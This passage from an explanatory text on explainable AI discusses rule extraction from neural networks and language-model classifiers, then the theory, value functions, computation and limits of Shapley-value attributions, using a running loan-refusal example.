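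Nguyen and colleagues note that the tree grows exponentially with the size of the network. The bank's network described at the start had 200 hidden units, so there could be up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 61 digits. Most would be impossible, but the rest would still be far too many to read. Converting a large network exactly into rules does not make it easier to understand, because the rules keep the complexity that people could not follow in the weights.

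### Rules for a single decision

A refused applicant needs only a rule that covers her own case. Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches for such a local rule, a condition that she meets and that is nearly sufficient for the network's output, whatever her other features are. In Vilone and Longo's example, a classifier detects whether a text is positive or negative, and the words "not bad" may be enough for the output "positive", almost regardless of the rest of the text.

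The precision of such a rule is the share of inputs meeting its condition for which the network gives the rule's output. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the condition. If 20 out of 1,000 applicants have an income below €2,000 and at least three missed payments, and the network refuses 19 of them, the rule that it refuses such applicants has a precision of 95% and a coverage of 2%.

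Raising a rule's precision usually lowers its coverage. Anchors starts with an empty condition, which covers everybody, and adds one feature at a time. At each step it estimates the precision of the candidates and keeps the best, stopping when the precision is high enough. Each added feature shrinks the group that the condition covers. A condition that listed every fact about the applicant would have perfect precision but would cover hardly anyone else. A recipient therefore needs to know a rule's coverage to judge how far she can generalise from it.

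Collecting local rules is an inefficient way to describe the whole network. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with Anchors, fidelity ranged from 79% to 97%. For a network that learned to steer a sheepdog, the collection contained about 2,500 rules, compared with 232 for the exact tree. The researchers suggest that each local rule covers only a small area and that many of these areas overlap.

### Rules for language models

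A credit application consists of named features that can serve as conditions in a rule. Text has no such ready-made features, and rules about single words fit language models badly, so researchers have looked for other conditions to use.

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal states. The researchers took language models trained to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary messages, and translated the states in their middle and later layers into the words those states most resemble. A condition in a J-Miner rule is that a particular word, such as "amazing", appears in this translation. The method selects the words that best separate the classifier's two outputs and fits a rule to them.

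Across six tasks, a rule with one such word agreed with the classifier on 76.7% of texts on average, and a rule with sixteen agreed on 88.8%, ranging from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. Rules based on sixteen words that literally occur in the text averaged 71.7%. The classes were fairly balanced, so always giving the more common output would have scored between 50% and 57%.

The word in a rule's condition is a label for an internal state of the network, but a reader could easily mistake it for a word in the message. In the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, the condition "amazing" was met at the word "soooo". On average, the word in a condition occurred in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the condition was met.

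Gao and colleagues also checked whether the rules point to text that affects the classifier's output. They deleted the words at which the most influential condition was met, then compared this with deleting the same number of random words. The targeted deletions moved the classifier's score in the direction the rule predicted more often than the random ones, by 12 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement alone because the test changes the input. It does not isolate the effect of a single condition, because deleting a word can change several at once.

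Some language models act as judges that label texts, for instance as harmful or harmless. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called GloVE and uses it to extract rules from two such judges, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. The rules' conditions are concepts like "distressing imagery". Since the judges output only a label, a separate language model suggests concepts that could support each label. LIME then identifies the words that influenced the judge, and another prompt removes any concept that these words do not support. When a judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish, the resulting explanation was that the question was harmful because of the cutting and the distressing imagery, despite the culinary context. GloVE merges similar concepts from many such explanations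 into general rules.

On seven data sets, GloVE's rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of texts and with Llama Guard on 57% to 97%. The rules are connected to the judge indirectly, because a different model proposes the reasons and the only check against the judge is LIME's list of words, which has its own errors.

Gajcin et al. then asked 18 colleagues to predict a judge's labels for ten prompts. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those who saw rules from an older method, GELPE, were right 58% of the time. The difference was not significant. Gajcin et al. conclude that people struggled to understand highly faithful rules. But the prompts came from XSTest, a data set on which GloVE's rules matched the two judges only 74% and 60% of the time. A participant who applied the rules perfectly would still have made many mistakes, so the low scores may be due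 as much to the rules' inaccuracy as to participants' difficulty understanding them.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, describe small parts of a language model instead of its final output. The model is GPT-2 small, from 2019. Its attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. A second network breaks each head's output down into recurring patterns called features, and the rules state when a feature becomes active. Friedman and colleagues distinguish three types:

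- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one item follows another at any distance. After a Canadian city and later the word "speaks", for instance, the feature for "English" becomes active.
- An absence rule suppresses the feature. If the city is Montreal, "English" becomes less likely.
- A counting rule depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

People usually interpret features by looking at texts that activate them strongly. This can reveal skip-gram rules but tends to miss absence rules, because texts where the feature is suppressed are not among the examples. Friedman and colleagues found that around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all. Describing the whole model would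 also take a very large number of rules. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the study sampled 100 features from each, so at 100 rules per feature the sample alone would take more than a million rules.

### From agreement to reasons

A surrogate can have high fidelity without explaining how the network decides. Suppose the bank's network refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. The rule "approve everyone" matches the network on all 950 approvals, so its fidelity is 95%, but it explains none of the refusals. A tree that identifies 40 of the refusals but also marks 30 approved applicants as refused agrees with the network on 960 applicants. This tree is fairly informative, but its fidelity is 96%, only one percentage point higher than that of the useless rule.

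Reporting agreement separately for refusals would remedy this, since the rule scores 0% on them and the tree 80%. One of Vilone and Longo's measures would also detect the problem, because it counts how many of the possible outputs a rule set ever predicts. TREPAN has a mild form of the same problem. With the settings described above, a branch on which the network refuses 3% of applicants would end in the leaf "approve", and the tree would not account for those refusals. Anchors does better because the empty condition has a precision of only 5% for a refused applicant, so the method has to find a condition that distinguishes her from the people the network approves.

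This also happens in practice. On XSTest, GELPE's rules agreed with Llama Guard slightly more often than GloVE's did, 63% against 60%. But Gajcin and colleagues also report an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the rules find most of the cases in a class with few false alarms. GELPE scored 0.08 and GloVE 0.66. The class is probably "harmful", in which case GELPE's rules missed nearly everything Llama Guard flagged, despite their higher fidelity.

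The surrogate and the network can also agree because both are right. Two good predictors of loan defaults will agree on most applicants even if they have nothing else in common. In Craven and Shavlik's promoter task, the network was right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%. If their errors had been independent, they would still have agreed on about 80% of the cases. The measured fidelity of 85.7% is not much higher, and the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network. For heart disease, the same calculation gives 72%, so the measured 94.1% is much stronger evidence that the tree had captured something specific to the network.

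The cases that the network gets wrong are more revealing, because a surrogate can't match them just by being right. Agreement on these cases is also what matters to an applicant who thinks the network has made a mistake about her. Lal and Mithal tested a simplified TREPAN that used only the training data instead of also creating new cases. On the car data, it agreed with the network on 95.1% of all test cases but on only 38.5% of the network's errors. The reported figures suggest that there were only about thirteen errors, so the exact percentage means little, but agreement was also lower on errors in the other three data sets. J-Miner's rules matched the classifier on 66.2% of its 281 errors, where guessing would give 50%. Gao and colleagues then refitted the rules' weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's outputs. Fidelity barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.7%, so most of the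 agreement did not depend on finding the weights that best reproduced the classifier's outputs.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A tree that matches the network on last year's applicants may stop matching it when the bank starts lending to students, even if the network has not changed. TREPAN's artificial applicants reduce this risk somewhat because they include combinations of features that are rare in the bank's records. However, they can also reduce fidelity on real applicants, since a tree of limited size may use its tests on combinations that never occur. A fidelity score is therefore of little use without a description of the inputs it was measured on.

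Several different surrogates can fit equally well. On a data set about room occupancy, Nguyen and colleagues obtained 99.95% fidelity from ordinary trees with about one condition per rule, and 99.96% from Extended C-Net with about six. Gao and colleagues fitted two kinds of J-Miner rule to each classifier, one that adds up weighted evidence and one that combines conditions with AND and OR. On texts expressing positive or negative feelings, these rules agreed with the classifier 84.3% and 81.8% of the time, respectively. Both give the right output for the message about Twilight, but for different reasons. In the weighted rule, "amazing" counts in favour of a positive label, but "bad" and "worse" outweigh it. In the other, "bad" and "worse" exclude a positive label from the start. The two rules differ on whether the classifier gave any weight to evidence for a positive label, and their fidelity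 is too similar to show which is right.

Gao and colleagues also provide direct evidence that agreement in output can improve while agreement in mechanism gets worse. They kept a sixteen-word rule fixed, but instead of reading its conditions from the classifier's internal states, they used a small separate model to predict from the text which conditions were met. When they trained this model only to reproduce the classifier's states, the rule agreed with the classifier on 91.1% of texts, more than it had with the real states. When they also trained the model on the classifier's outputs, agreement rose to 93.3%. But its predictions of the internal states became less accurate, with the F1 score falling from 0.686 to 0.655, and it got all sixteen conditions right for only 17% of texts. Choosing between the two versions by fidelity would therefore favour the one that matched the classifier's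 internal states less closely. In general, a surrogate can agree with a model and still conceal a feature that the model uses.

Exact conversion removes some of these doubts. If the rules match the network on every possible input, they also give its decision for an applicant whose income is €400 higher, so they can support beliefs about what a change would do. They still do not describe the steps of the calculation. In the tomato network, both hidden units are on for exactly the same tomatoes, and either one alone would produce the same decisions. The exact rule does not show that half of the hidden layer is redundant, which a developer would want to know.

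### Proving that a rule holds

A bank might extract rules with an imperfect method and check them afterwards. To verify a single rule, it would have to show that no possible applicant meets the rule's condition but gets a different output from the one the rule predicts. Wurm proved that this problem is co-NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

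One half of the proof shows that a computer can quickly confirm that a rule is wrong if it is given a list of which units are on and which are off for some applicant who breaks the rule. The list reduces the network to linear formulas, which the computer can use to check that such an applicant is possible. Without the list, there may be no better option than to try one list after another, and the number of possible lists doubles with every unit. EC-DT's trees grow so large for the same reason.

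The other half shows that checking rules is at least as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Wurm turns the formula into a network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. The network outputs 1 if the inputs correspond to a choice that makes the formula true, and less than 1 otherwise. The rule "the output is always below 1" holds exactly when no such choice exists, so a fast way to check rules would also solve satisfiability quickly. The result covers propositional, oblique and m-of-n rules, so using simpler rules does not avoid the difficulty.

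Thrun's 1995 method could check an m-of-n rule against a network, and Craven and Shavlik had mentioned it before Wurm wrote that he knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. Wurm's contribution is to show how hard verification is in the worst case. Particular networks may be much easier to check, and for one with ten hidden units a computer can go through all 1,024 combinations.

For larger networks, the bank can use sampling instead. If it draws 1,000 applicants at random from those who meet the condition, and the network refuses all of them, the bank can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of that group. Sampling takes far less computation than a proof and is probably good enough for a summary of the bank's lending. It is less useful to an applicant who believes she is one of the exceptions, but the bank can easily check her case by running the network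 on her application.

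## Shapley values and the meaning of a missing feature

An extracted rule gives the conditions for a refusal but not how much each condition mattered. In the loan example, the applicant's score was 0.444 above the average, and the bar chart divides this difference among the facts in her file. The method comes from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to share a group's earnings among its members when smaller groups of them could also have earned something.

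### Dividing a group's earnings

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) illustrates the method with a market for gloves. Ann owns a left glove, and Bea and Carl each own a right one. A pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless, so the three can earn $1 between them. Nobody can form a pair without Ann, but she needs Bea or Carl to form one.

In Shapley's method, the players arrive in random order and each gets credit for what their arrival adds to the earnings. If Ann comes first, Bea second and Carl third, Bea completes the pair and gets the dollar. Ann completes the pair in four of the six possible orders, and Bea and Carl in one each, so on average Ann gets 2/3 of a dollar and the others get 1/6 each. Under pure competition the price of right gloves would fall to zero, because there are too many of them, but under Shapley's method their owners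 get a little credit for their bargaining power.

In general, let v(S) be the amount that a coalition S can earn, and n the number of players. The Shapley value of player i is

sᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is what i adds by joining S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. They can arrive in |S|! orders, the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and the whole group in n! orders. Ann adds $1 to {Bea} with probability 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6, $1 to {Carl} with the same probability, and $1 to {Bea, Carl} with probability 2! × 0!/3! = 1/3. The total is again 2/3.

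Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies a short list of axioms, which authors now usually state as four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the group plays two games and pools the earnings, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

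Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three, because Shapley's version of efficiency already denies a share to players who add nothing.

The glove market also shows why only one formula satisfies the axioms. The market is the sum of two simpler games minus a third. The first pays $1 if Ann and Bea are both present, the second pays $1 if Ann and Carl are, and the third pays $1 only if all three are. Under the axioms, the necessary players in each simple game must split the dollar equally and anyone else must get nothing. Ann's share is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. The same argument applies to every game, because every game breaks down into simple games like these.

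### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on this scheme in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), following earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, among others. The features are the players, and the earnings are the difference between the model's output and the baseline. Efficiency is why the applicant's bars add up exactly to her score.

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with a slightly different set of properties, and the main addition is consistency. Suppose the bank replaces its network with one in which missed payments add at least as much to the score as before, whichever other features are present. Consistency requires that the bar for missed payments does not shrink. Among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values are consistent, match the model's output and assign zero to absent features.

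The value function v is hard to define for a neural network. Ann can sell a glove to Bea without Carl, but the bank's network needs all twenty features to produce an output, so it can't assess an applicant from income alone. Setting the other nineteen to zero would instead describe an applicant aged zero with no debts and no job.

One older method trains a separate model for every set of features. With twenty features this means more than a million models, and the bank uses only one of them. Most methods therefore keep the network and replace the missing features with substitute values, usually many times. They define v(S) as the network's average output. The rule for choosing the substitutes then determines the value function.

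Shapley's theorem does not determine which rule to choose. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, note that the values are unique for a given v, but that each v produces a different set. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, go further and call the uniqueness result meaningless for models, since methods that all cite it give very different numbers. That is a little harsh, because the theorem still settles how to divide the credit once v is chosen.

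### A copied feature

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a two-feature example to show how much Shapley values depend on the substitutes. As an illustration, let x₁ be 1 if the bank's own records show a missed payment and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be a credit agency's record of the same fact. The two always agree, and half of all applicants have missed a payment. The model uses only the bank's record, so f = x₁. An applicant with (1, 1) gets an output of 1. The average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the features.

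Marginal filling-in draws the missing feature's value from all applicants, while conditional filling-in draws it only from applicants with the same value for the known feature.

| Known features | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ is the known feature. Marginal filling-in sets x₁ to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 1/2. Everyone whose agency record is 1 also has a bank record of 1, so conditional filling-in always sets x₁ to 1 and the output is always 1.

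The two features can arrive in either order. With marginal filling-in, x₁ adds 1/2 in both orders and x₂ adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. With conditional filling-in, whichever feature arrives first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4. The model, the applicant and the formula are the same in both cases, so the filling-in method alone determines whether the agency's record is assigned no influence or as much as the bank's.

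### Faithful to the model or to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling-in. Because the conditional distribution is hard to compute, they assumed that the features are independent and used marginal filling-in as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal filling-in, and they wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve it by computing the conditional version more accurately.

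Their argument separates the applicant's real features from the numbers entered into the program. The two records of a missed payment occur together in reality, but a clerk can change one entry without changing the other. To find an input's effect on the output, one sets that input and lets the rest vary as they normally do, which is marginal filling-in. This requires no theory of how income, debts and missed payments affect one another, because the only causal claim is that the inputs determine the output.

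Under conditional filling-in, x₂ gets 1/4 from a model that ignores it. This doesn't strictly violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom is about v, and in the conditional v, learning the agency's record raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. But Sundararajan and Najmi point out that people naturally read the axioms as properties of the model. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, and the other seven also had non-zero conditional Shapley values. An auditor who saw such numbers could wrongly accuse a model of using a feature.

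The usual objection to marginal filling-in is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. In the copied-feature example, it needs the output for (0, 1), a nonexistent applicant whose two records disagree. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) mentions teenage grandmothers, and TREPAN's artificial 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job is a similar case. This does no harm when f = x₁, but a trained network's data contains no such people, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. Those outputs still go into the averages that determine a real applicant's bars. But *Rational Shapley Values* adds that users and regulators may want to know how a model treats hypothetical cases once it is in use.

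Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal values, which are true to the model, and conditional values, which are true to the data, depends on the purpose. They support this with one experiment for each kind of value.

For the model's side, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the features to their average values one by one, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. However, the result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model with weight βᵢ, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is

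sᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

and this is also exactly how much the model's output, here the log odds of default, falls when the feature moves to its average. The experiment illustrates what marginal values measure, but it couldn't have come out the other way.

The result of the second experiment was less predetermined. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature out of a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional values gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test would want that credit, but she could also get much of the benefit by fitting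 an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, and computing marginal values for that model.

Conditional Shapley values may also be useful in audits. Chen and colleagues studied a model of five-year mortality that did not include body mass index, and found that the index still had a nonzero conditional Shapley value because it correlated with waist size and other inputs. A bank that has removed a sensitive feature could use the same method to look for substitutes, although they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find them.

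Marginal values are the better choice for the refused applicant because she wants to know what drove her score. A conditional value of 0.15 for income could come entirely from other features that income helps to predict. Marginal values still have the problem of impossible inputs, and its severity depends on how strongly the bank's features are correlated.

### Other ways to fill in a feature

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight value functions that require little enough computation for commercial use, and tested them with fraud analysts. The table applies the main types to the applicant with (1, 1).

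| Value function | Source of the substitute values | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | One reference applicant with no missed payment | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline (1, 1) | One reference applicant with a missed payment | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | All past applicants | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | Past applicants who share the known features | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Counterfactual | Past applicants with an output of 0 | 1 | 0 |

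A fixed baseline needs only one run of the network per coalition, but the choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's Shapley value. An income of €2,100 would probably raise the applicant's risk score relative to an average income of €3,000, but would lower it relative to an income of zero.

Counterfactual value functions take the substitutes from cases with a different outcome, so the bars compare a refused applicant with people the bank approved. The bank can pick such people from its records, or have an algorithm search for altered versions of the applicant that the network would approve. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that the search is slow and its results vary a lot.

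Conditional filling-in needs past applicants who match the known features, and there may be none. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case, where each of an applicant's values is unique in the data, such as an income recorded to the cent. Whichever feature comes first then identifies her and is credited with the whole difference from the average, so all the features get equal shares, even those the model ignores. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this, but the results then depend on how close values must be to count as a match. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead estimates the missing values with large networks pretrained on tables. It describes conditional values as the standard, which is true of the definition, but KernelSHAP normally fills in missing features marginally.

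The word "interventional" has two meanings here. Janzing and Chen and their colleagues use it for marginal filling-in, because they imagine intervening on the program's inputs. In *Rational Shapley Values* and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), it means intervening on the world and letting the other features respond. In the second sense, the answer to the copied-feature example depends on which way the copying goes. If the agency copies the bank's record, changing the agency's copy doesn't affect the bank's record, and the values are 1/2 and 0. If the bank copies the agency's record, they are 1/4 and 1/4. Few people could draw the whole causal diagram for twenty features of a loan applicant.

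*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) attempts a compromise by multiplying the model's output for each filled-in input by the probability of that input, so impossible applicants contribute nothing. However, the bars then add up to a difference between two such products and no longer to the applicant's score. The method also doesn't settle the dispute over copies, since both records get 1/4 again with the baseline (0, 0). Létoffé and colleagues object to averages altogether because they can produce misleading scores. They instead define v by logical guarantees. Roughly, a coalition gets a nonzero value only if fixing its features guarantees the output, whatever the others are. The bank's record guarantees an output of 1 and the agency's copy doesn't, so the bank's record would get all the credit.

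### Computing the values

With d features there are 2ᵈ coalitions, so each additional feature doubles the number. The bank's twenty features give 1,048,576 coalitions. If the bank fills in the missing features in each coalition with values from 100 past applicants, a single chart takes about 105 million runs of the network.

The simplest shortcut is sampling. The computer draws a random order of the features and a random past applicant, then switches that person's features to the refused applicant's values one at a time in that order, recording how much the score changes at each step. The average change over many draws estimates the feature's marginal Shapley value. Because the estimate is random, two runs can give different charts, and halving the error takes about four times as many draws. If the typical error is 0.04, the applicant's low income (0.15) and existing debts (0.094) could easily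 swap ranks.

KernelSHAP gets more accuracy out of the same number of runs by borrowing from LIME. LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs for altered inputs, represents each altered input as a row of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a feature keeps its value and 0 means that LIME has removed it. It then chooses the numbers in

g = s₀ + s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ + … + s_d z_d

so that g is close to the network's output, where each z is 1 or 0. It gives more weight to rows with few removals and penalises sums that use many features. Its inventors chose the weights by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee showed that the resulting numbers are generally not Shapley values. For instance, they may not add up to the score.

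KernelSHAP fits the same kind of sum but drops the penalty and gives a coalition S the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that the best-fitting numbers are then the Shapley values. With twenty features, a coalition of one or of nineteen counts nearly 50,000 times as much as a coalition of ten. LIME favours inputs close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives just as much weight to inputs with almost everything removed. The empty and the full coalition get infinite weight, which forces the sum to match the baseline and the applicant's score exactly.

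In the copied-feature example, the regression gives both single-feature coalitions the same weight, and the two Shapley values must add up to 1/2. With marginal filling-in, the targets are 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which already add up to 1/2, so the fit is exact. With conditional filling-in, the target is 1/2 for each feature. These add up to 1, so the closest fit is 1/4 each.

KernelSHAP usually uses only a sample of the coalitions, so its results are estimates as well. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared a penalised version of the regression with sampling feature orders on two decision trees, one of which used only 3 of 100 features. The regression was much more accurate on both. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one of a family of methods that fit a simple function to a model around one input.

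Faster methods exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. DeepSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, uses the fact that a neural network consists of small parts whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. Suppose a rectified linear unit receives a sum of 3 for the applicant and −1 for the baseline. Its outputs are 3 and 0, so a change of 4 in the sum produced a change of 3 in the output, and DeepSHAP gives the unit a multiplier of 3/4. It works backwards from the score to the inputs, multiplying and adding these multipliers along the connections. The method is very fast, but it treats the network as if it were linear between the baseline and the applicant, so the result is approximate when features interact.

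TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees and sums of trees, including the surrogate trees that rule extraction produces. Each leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. If a path tests three features, only their eight coalitions matter for that leaf, and every other feature has a Shapley value of zero for that leaf. By additivity, a feature's Shapley value for the whole tree is the sum of its values for the leaves. TreeSHAP organises this calculation so that the work grows with the size of the tree and doesn't double with each feature, and the result has no sampling error.

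The meaning of older TreeSHAP charts is less clear. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg which distribution the method assumed, he answered that it was the one "generated by the tree", which is neither of the two in dispute. Janzing and colleagues report that the software has since changed, and *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes TreeSHAP as marginal, so the name can refer to different value functions.

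A fraud system may have only milliseconds for each payment. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore trained a second network to output the Shapley values directly. It learns from many inputs by minimising the same weighted error as KernelSHAP, and then needs only one run per case. They compared it with KernelSHAP run with a large number of samples. With a fixed baseline of zero, the value function that gave the closest match, the two methods agreed on the most important feature about 90% of the time. Roughly one person in ten would therefore see a different main reason from the one KernelSHAP gives, and the chart would not show the disagreement.

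### Images and text

A scanned payslip has millions of pixels, and changing one of them hardly ever affects the output. LIME therefore divides an image into patches of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and treats each patch as a feature. To remove a patch, LIME replaces it with an average of the pixels around it. Smaller images can be divided more finely. For pictures of handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee treated each pixel as a feature and used 50,000 samples per explanation.

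The problem of impossible inputs is easy to see in an image. If the software removes the applicant's net pay from a payslip by painting over that line in grey, the payslip looks more like a forgery, and a network trained to detect tampering may well respond to the grey patch. The line's Shapley value would then partly measure the network's response to the patch.

With language models, the natural feature is a token, a word or piece of a word, which the software removes by deleting it from the prompt. The output is also text, so v must convert it to a number. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, describe how TokenSHAP does this. It deletes various sets of tokens, runs the model on each shortened prompt and measures how similar the response is to the original. A token scores highly if responses are more similar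 to the original when it is present. The similarity measure, TF-IDF, compares the words in the two texts and gives rare words more weight, so it would rate two programs that do the same thing with different variable names as fairly dissimilar, and "the payment is valid" and "the payment is not valid" as nearly the same.

Scores for single tokens are also hard to read when a prompt has hundreds of them. SyntaxSHAP uses the grammar of the sentence to keep related words together. FeatureSHAP, which Vitale and colleagues developed for programming tasks, scores larger units, such as the task description or one of its constraints, and uses similarity measures suited to each task. When they added passages that didn't change the model's output to prompts, FeatureSHAP gave those passages negligible scores. This is some evidence that the method works, because the test did not guarantee low scores.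 Shapley values also depend on shortened prompts, where an irrelevant passage might be the only text left and could affect the output.

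## What can be concluded from a Shapley attribution

Even if the bank fills in missing features marginally and computes the refused applicant's bars exactly, she still has to work out what they imply. She might infer that a feature with a zero score doesn't matter, that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, or that she should change the feature with the largest score. Researchers reason like this too. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote a clinical-trial study that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

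A positive score does not imply that increasing a feature would increase the model's output, even for a linear model, where a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. In such a model, the applicant's income would have a positive score because its weight is negative and her income is below average, but earning more would lower her predicted risk. She can correct for this by checking whether her income is above or below average, but that correction can fail for a neural network.

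### A decisive feature with a score of zero

All three inferences fail for a model with two yes-or-no features from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). The paper gives only the numbers, and the loan setting here is invented. A network sets the surcharge on a customer's interest rate. Customers on a flat-rate plan (x₁ = 1) pay 1 percentage point whatever their payment record. Other customers (x₁ = 0) pay 1.5 points if they have missed payments (x₂ = 1) and get a discount of 0.5 points if they haven't (x₂ = 0). The four kinds of customer are equally common.

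One customer is on the flat-rate plan, has missed payments and pays a surcharge of 1 point. The value function is the average surcharge of the customers who match her on the known features.

| Known features | Customers who match | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four kinds | 3/4 |
| Plan | Flat-rate, any record | 1 |
| Missed payments | Missed payments, on or off the plan | 5/4 |
| Both | Flat-rate with missed payments | 1 |

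If the plan comes first, it raises the average from 3/4 to 1, contributing +1/4. If it comes after the missed payments, it lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, contributing −1/4. Each order has probability 1/2, so the plan's Shapley value is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. The missed payments add 1/2 if they come first and nothing if they come second, so their Shapley value is 1/4. Because the two features are independent, filling in an absent feature from its marginal or conditional distribution gives the same result.

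On the flat-rate plan, the customer's surcharge would still be 1 point if she had missed no payments. It would change only if she left the plan, and would then rise to 1.5 points. Yet from these scores she would conclude that her missed payments cost her money and that the plan made no difference.

### Relevant features

Létoffé and colleagues compare the scores with a logical notion of relevance. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee. Such an explanation is like a rule from Anchors with 100% precision over all possible inputs. A feature is relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation of it. The only abductive explanation of the customer's surcharge contains just her plan, so her missed payments are irrelevant.

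Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, prove that a smallest set of changes that alters the output never includes a change to an irrelevant feature. The customer's missed payments are irrelevant, so she can leave them out of any plan to change her surcharge.

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, not Shapley's formula. The value function v is an average of outputs, so it depends on how large the outputs are for customers quite unlike the one being explained. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) shows how large this effect can be by setting the two surcharges off the plan to 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. The plan then scores 0 and the missed payments score α, for any α except zero. The example above has α = 1/4. With α = 100, the surcharges off the plan would be −599 and 201, and missed payments would score 100 for a customer who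 pays 1 point whatever her record. A model's maker can similarly manipulate attributions by changing the outputs for inputs that few or no real people have.

Later results show that the problem isn't confined to this contrived example. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score in absolute value. In a 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues reproduce the zero score in a continuous model whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, so this kind of smoothness doesn't prevent it.

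These proofs don't show how often the problem occurs. Huang and Marques-Silva checked for it in two published decision trees. In a medical tree with nine features, at least one irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients (19.7%). In a tree that sorts fruit into ripe and unripe, this happened for 82 of 486 possible fruits. For small models of five other data sets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. None of these models is a neural network, and the calculations treat every combination of feature values as equally likely.

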